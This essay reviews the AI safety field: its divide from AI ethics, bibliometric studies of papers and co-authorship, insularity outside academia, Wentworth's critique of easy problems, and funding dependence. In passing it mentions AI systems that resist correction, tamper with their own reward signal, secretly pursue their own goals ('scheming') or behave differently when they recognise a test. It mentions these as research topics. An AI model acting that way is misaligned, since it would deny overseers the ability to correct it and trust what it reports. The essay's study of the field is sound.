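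Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how divided AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used 216 keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled a paper pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author based on the combined keywords from all of that author's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors with the same label, which Roytburg and Miller present as evidence of a schism.

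Part of this result follows from Roytburg and Miller's method. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would count towards both of their labels, and at least one of them would become mixed. So two authors with these labels can never have written a paper together, however closely the fields work together. Roytburg and Miller compared their figure with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but this can't correct for the problem, because shuffling breaks the connection between people's labels and their joint papers. A single keyword from the other list was enough to make an author mixed, and 51% of authors were.

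The distances between authors are more informative. The table shows the share of author pairs linked by a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller would expect chains of five steps or fewer to connect 21.5% of safety–ethics author pairs by chance. The actual share is lower, so there is some separation, but the share is lower still for pairs of ethics authors. This looks more like a fairly tight safety network next to a looser ethics one than like two widely separated camps.

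Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. The figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence comes from the way a few prolific people connect any co-author network.

The topics of AI ethics and AI safety research may be converging, even if collaborations are not. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The two sets have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Part of this similarity may come from researchers using the same AI writing tools, which makes their papers sound more alike whatever they study.

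They also found many shared concerns, such as unreliable benchmarks and systems that nobody can explain, though often with different reasons behind them. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that someone can hold a system's makers to account after it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two groups work together on these problems before settling their moral and political differences. This seems sensible, but neither study covered who cites whom, so we still don't know how much the two groups read each other's work.

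### What safety papers cover

Before that comparison, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had argued in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that tying AI safety to existential risk defines it too narrowly. In their view, this drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general. To show the range of other safety work, they searched two large databases in November 2023 for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and added papers found by following references from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 candidates after screening and full reading.

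Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, which make a system fail when its data are messy or unusual. The smallest concerned undesirable behaviour, such as an AI that resists correction or tampers with its own reward signal, and included the few papers on extinction. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the engineering that keeps aircraft and power stations safe.

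These results partly reflect how the review searched. Its search terms included "robust", a word statisticians and engineers have used for decades, and it left out the forums and most of the unreviewed papers where people worried about extinction usually publish. The review shows that a lot of work fits the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, but not that the people doing this work form one research community. This is still good news for field-builders, because it suggests there are many potential colleagues who already have jobs.

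*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) deliberately defines safety narrowly, much as AI companies do in their own safety policies. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract, and found 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

| What the abstract shows | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
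| Relies on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Includes studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Uses evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This is partly because of the definitions, under which the classifier normally labeled work on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva acknowledges this problem and also examines the wording of 254 papers on race, only three of which describe the harm in safety terms.

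Some of the other 251 report that filters for toxic language, and even training meant to align a model, can harm speakers of African American English. This should interest any safety researcher, because judging whether a safety filter works includes checking whose harmless remarks it blocks. These results were published as ethics research, and only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three specialised ethics conferences. Ethics researchers cross over more, publishing about two-thirds of their papers at the general conferences where safety researchers publish.

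Silva explains the pattern using the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he represented all of humanity. On this view, safety researchers count something as a catastrophe only if it would affect him. The figures are consistent with that, but they also fit a more ordinary explanation. A paper on the inner workings of a neural network may mention no people because its subject is technical, like that of a paper on sorting algorithms. Comparing safety papers with ordinary machine-learning papers would help show whether the omission is specific to AI safety or common in machine learning generally.

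### What safety researchers gained and lost by leaving universities

Ethics researchers built much of their field around academic conferences, while many safety researchers worked outside them. Transformer argues that the safety researchers avoided academia's delays but also lost some of its checks.

The researchers who left academia had good reasons. Until recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, so a student who wanted to study it would have struggled to find a supervisor. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and the companies that can may not let outsiders examine them. Publication is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT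 write their reviews. On LessWrong, an author can get detailed criticism much sooner.

But that criticism comes mostly from people who already share the author's assumptions. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. Some said they didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. The most worrying reason was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Researchers who believe this are less likely to find out that a stranger has already solved their problem. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability do keep rediscovering existing methods.

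A group of researchers quoted by Transformer raises a similar concern about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compare these studies to attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, when researchers hoping for a breakthrough read too much into what the animals did. Most of the papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon. The critics want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

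Friendship and money strengthen these ties. Many safety researchers live near one another, and some share houses or are couples. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article. It is mildly reassuring that the magazine is willing to criticise its funder's field. Its sources generally thought people handled such conflicts of interest in good faith.

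Researchers who join AI companies face a different restriction. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and hardly any were about its rigour. People therefore avoided projects they expected the company to block. This is a serious problem, but it comes from commercial pressure, and scientists at a tobacco company would face it too.

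The article relies on interviews, some anonymous, and doesn't measure how often insular research turns out to be wrong. Its description also fits the older core of the field better than the newer parts. Conferences accepted hundreds of safety papers in 2025, all after peer review. The core may still be slow to take in newcomers. In the life sciences, when a subfield's leading scientist died, fewer outsiders entered if the subfield was tightly knit.

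### Working where the light is

Some of the harshest criticism comes from inside the community. In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a post-mortem on LessWrong called *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compares most of his colleagues to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his view, they work on problems that are easy to make progress on rather than those that will decide whether humanity survives.

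Wentworth thinks this happens mainly through selection. A newcomer who sees how hard the central problems are usually makes no progress on them, gets discouraged and leaves. Another newcomer finds an easier problem, along with a reason to believe it is important, and soon has results to show to funders and students. After several years the field consists mostly of people who found easier problems, even if nobody intended that. AI companies strengthen this selection, because an executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer advisers who think this can be done safely. Wentworth would recruit fewer people through student effective altruism groups and more people with the technical training of a physics postdoc.

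In Silva's data, interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training account for 72% of safety papers. Control, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risks together account for only 28 papers out of 2,182. Training programmes may contribute to this imbalance, since a fellow with 12 weeks needs a project that can produce something in that time.

The evidence on funding is less clear. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, found that money and attention rarely coincide. It reports that interpretability has received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. If so, grants did not make the subject popular. But many interpretability researchers work for companies, and grant totals do not include their salaries.

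Wentworth assumes that his colleagues are working on the wrong things, refers readers to earlier arguments, and says that answering everybody's reasons would take hundreds of pages. Those reasons still deserve an answer. Scientists often succeed by choosing problems they can solve, as Delbrück did with phages. Researchers can also now experiment on systems that behave deceptively in tests, which they could only speculate about in 2010. People who work on control add that getting useful work safely out of early systems may be enough, because those systems could then help with the harder problems.

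The alternative has a poor record so far. MIRI worked for years on the kind of theory Wentworth considers neglected. In 2020 it announced that its main line of research had largely failed, and it later moved most of its effort to policy and public communication. This makes it understandable that funders wanted something else, though it doesn't show that the theoretical problems are unimportant.

Wentworth's best response would be that the phage comparison assumes what he disputes. Heredity works similarly in phages and mice, but a method that works on today's models could fail on one capable enough to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers could make this disagreement easier to settle by stating in advance which results on stronger models would persuade them to drop a method.

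People in the field don't even agree on which problems are important. In an EA Forum thread that guneyulasturker started about mistakes in building the field, one commenter argues that AI safety has wrongly assumed that any very capable system will resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive. If that is right, some of the problems that Wentworth wants more people to work on may not arise, and sending physicists to solve them would be a mistake.

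### Which faults come from building a field

These faults may not come from deliberate building if they also appear in fields that nobody set out to build. Cliques, for example, are common in small scientific groups, whose members become friends, develop a private vocabulary and find it awkward to criticise one another, as happened in the Resilience Alliance. Established fields can be just as exclusive, as when cryobiologists shut cryonicists out of their professional societies. The distance between AI safety and AI ethics probably has similarly ordinary causes, since the two groups learned different methods and go to different conferences.

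Dependence on a single funder is more clearly a result of building the community deliberately. A physicist who disagrees with one grants committee can apply to another, but for years a safety researcher who thought Open Philanthropy's assumptions were wrong had few other funders to apply to. This has become less of a problem. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and few of the safety papers at the main conferences thank Open Philanthropy. Deliberate building also produced training programmes that choose people partly for their interest in the founders' worries, and fellowships too short for a hard problem. Funders could change both fairly easily, for example by offering some fellows two years and choosing others because they disagree with the founders.

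When people build a field for a purpose, their choice of purpose also determines what the field will neglect. The founders of AI safety were worried about extinction and recruited people who shared that worry, which gave the field a narrow idea of harm. Without them there might have been hardly any research on extinction, while work on discrimination had other founders and its own conferences. Their choice is easier to defend for a small group working on one neglected problem than for a field that now advises governments on what "safe" means.

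Nobody has yet measured how many errors the lack of outside review causes. A funder could find out fairly cheaply by paying researchers with no stake in the results to try to reproduce 50 influential findings from the community's forums and 50 from ordinary machine-learning conferences. If both sets held up equally well, the lack of outside review would be much less worrying. If the forum findings did worse, the funder would know which ones to stop relying on.
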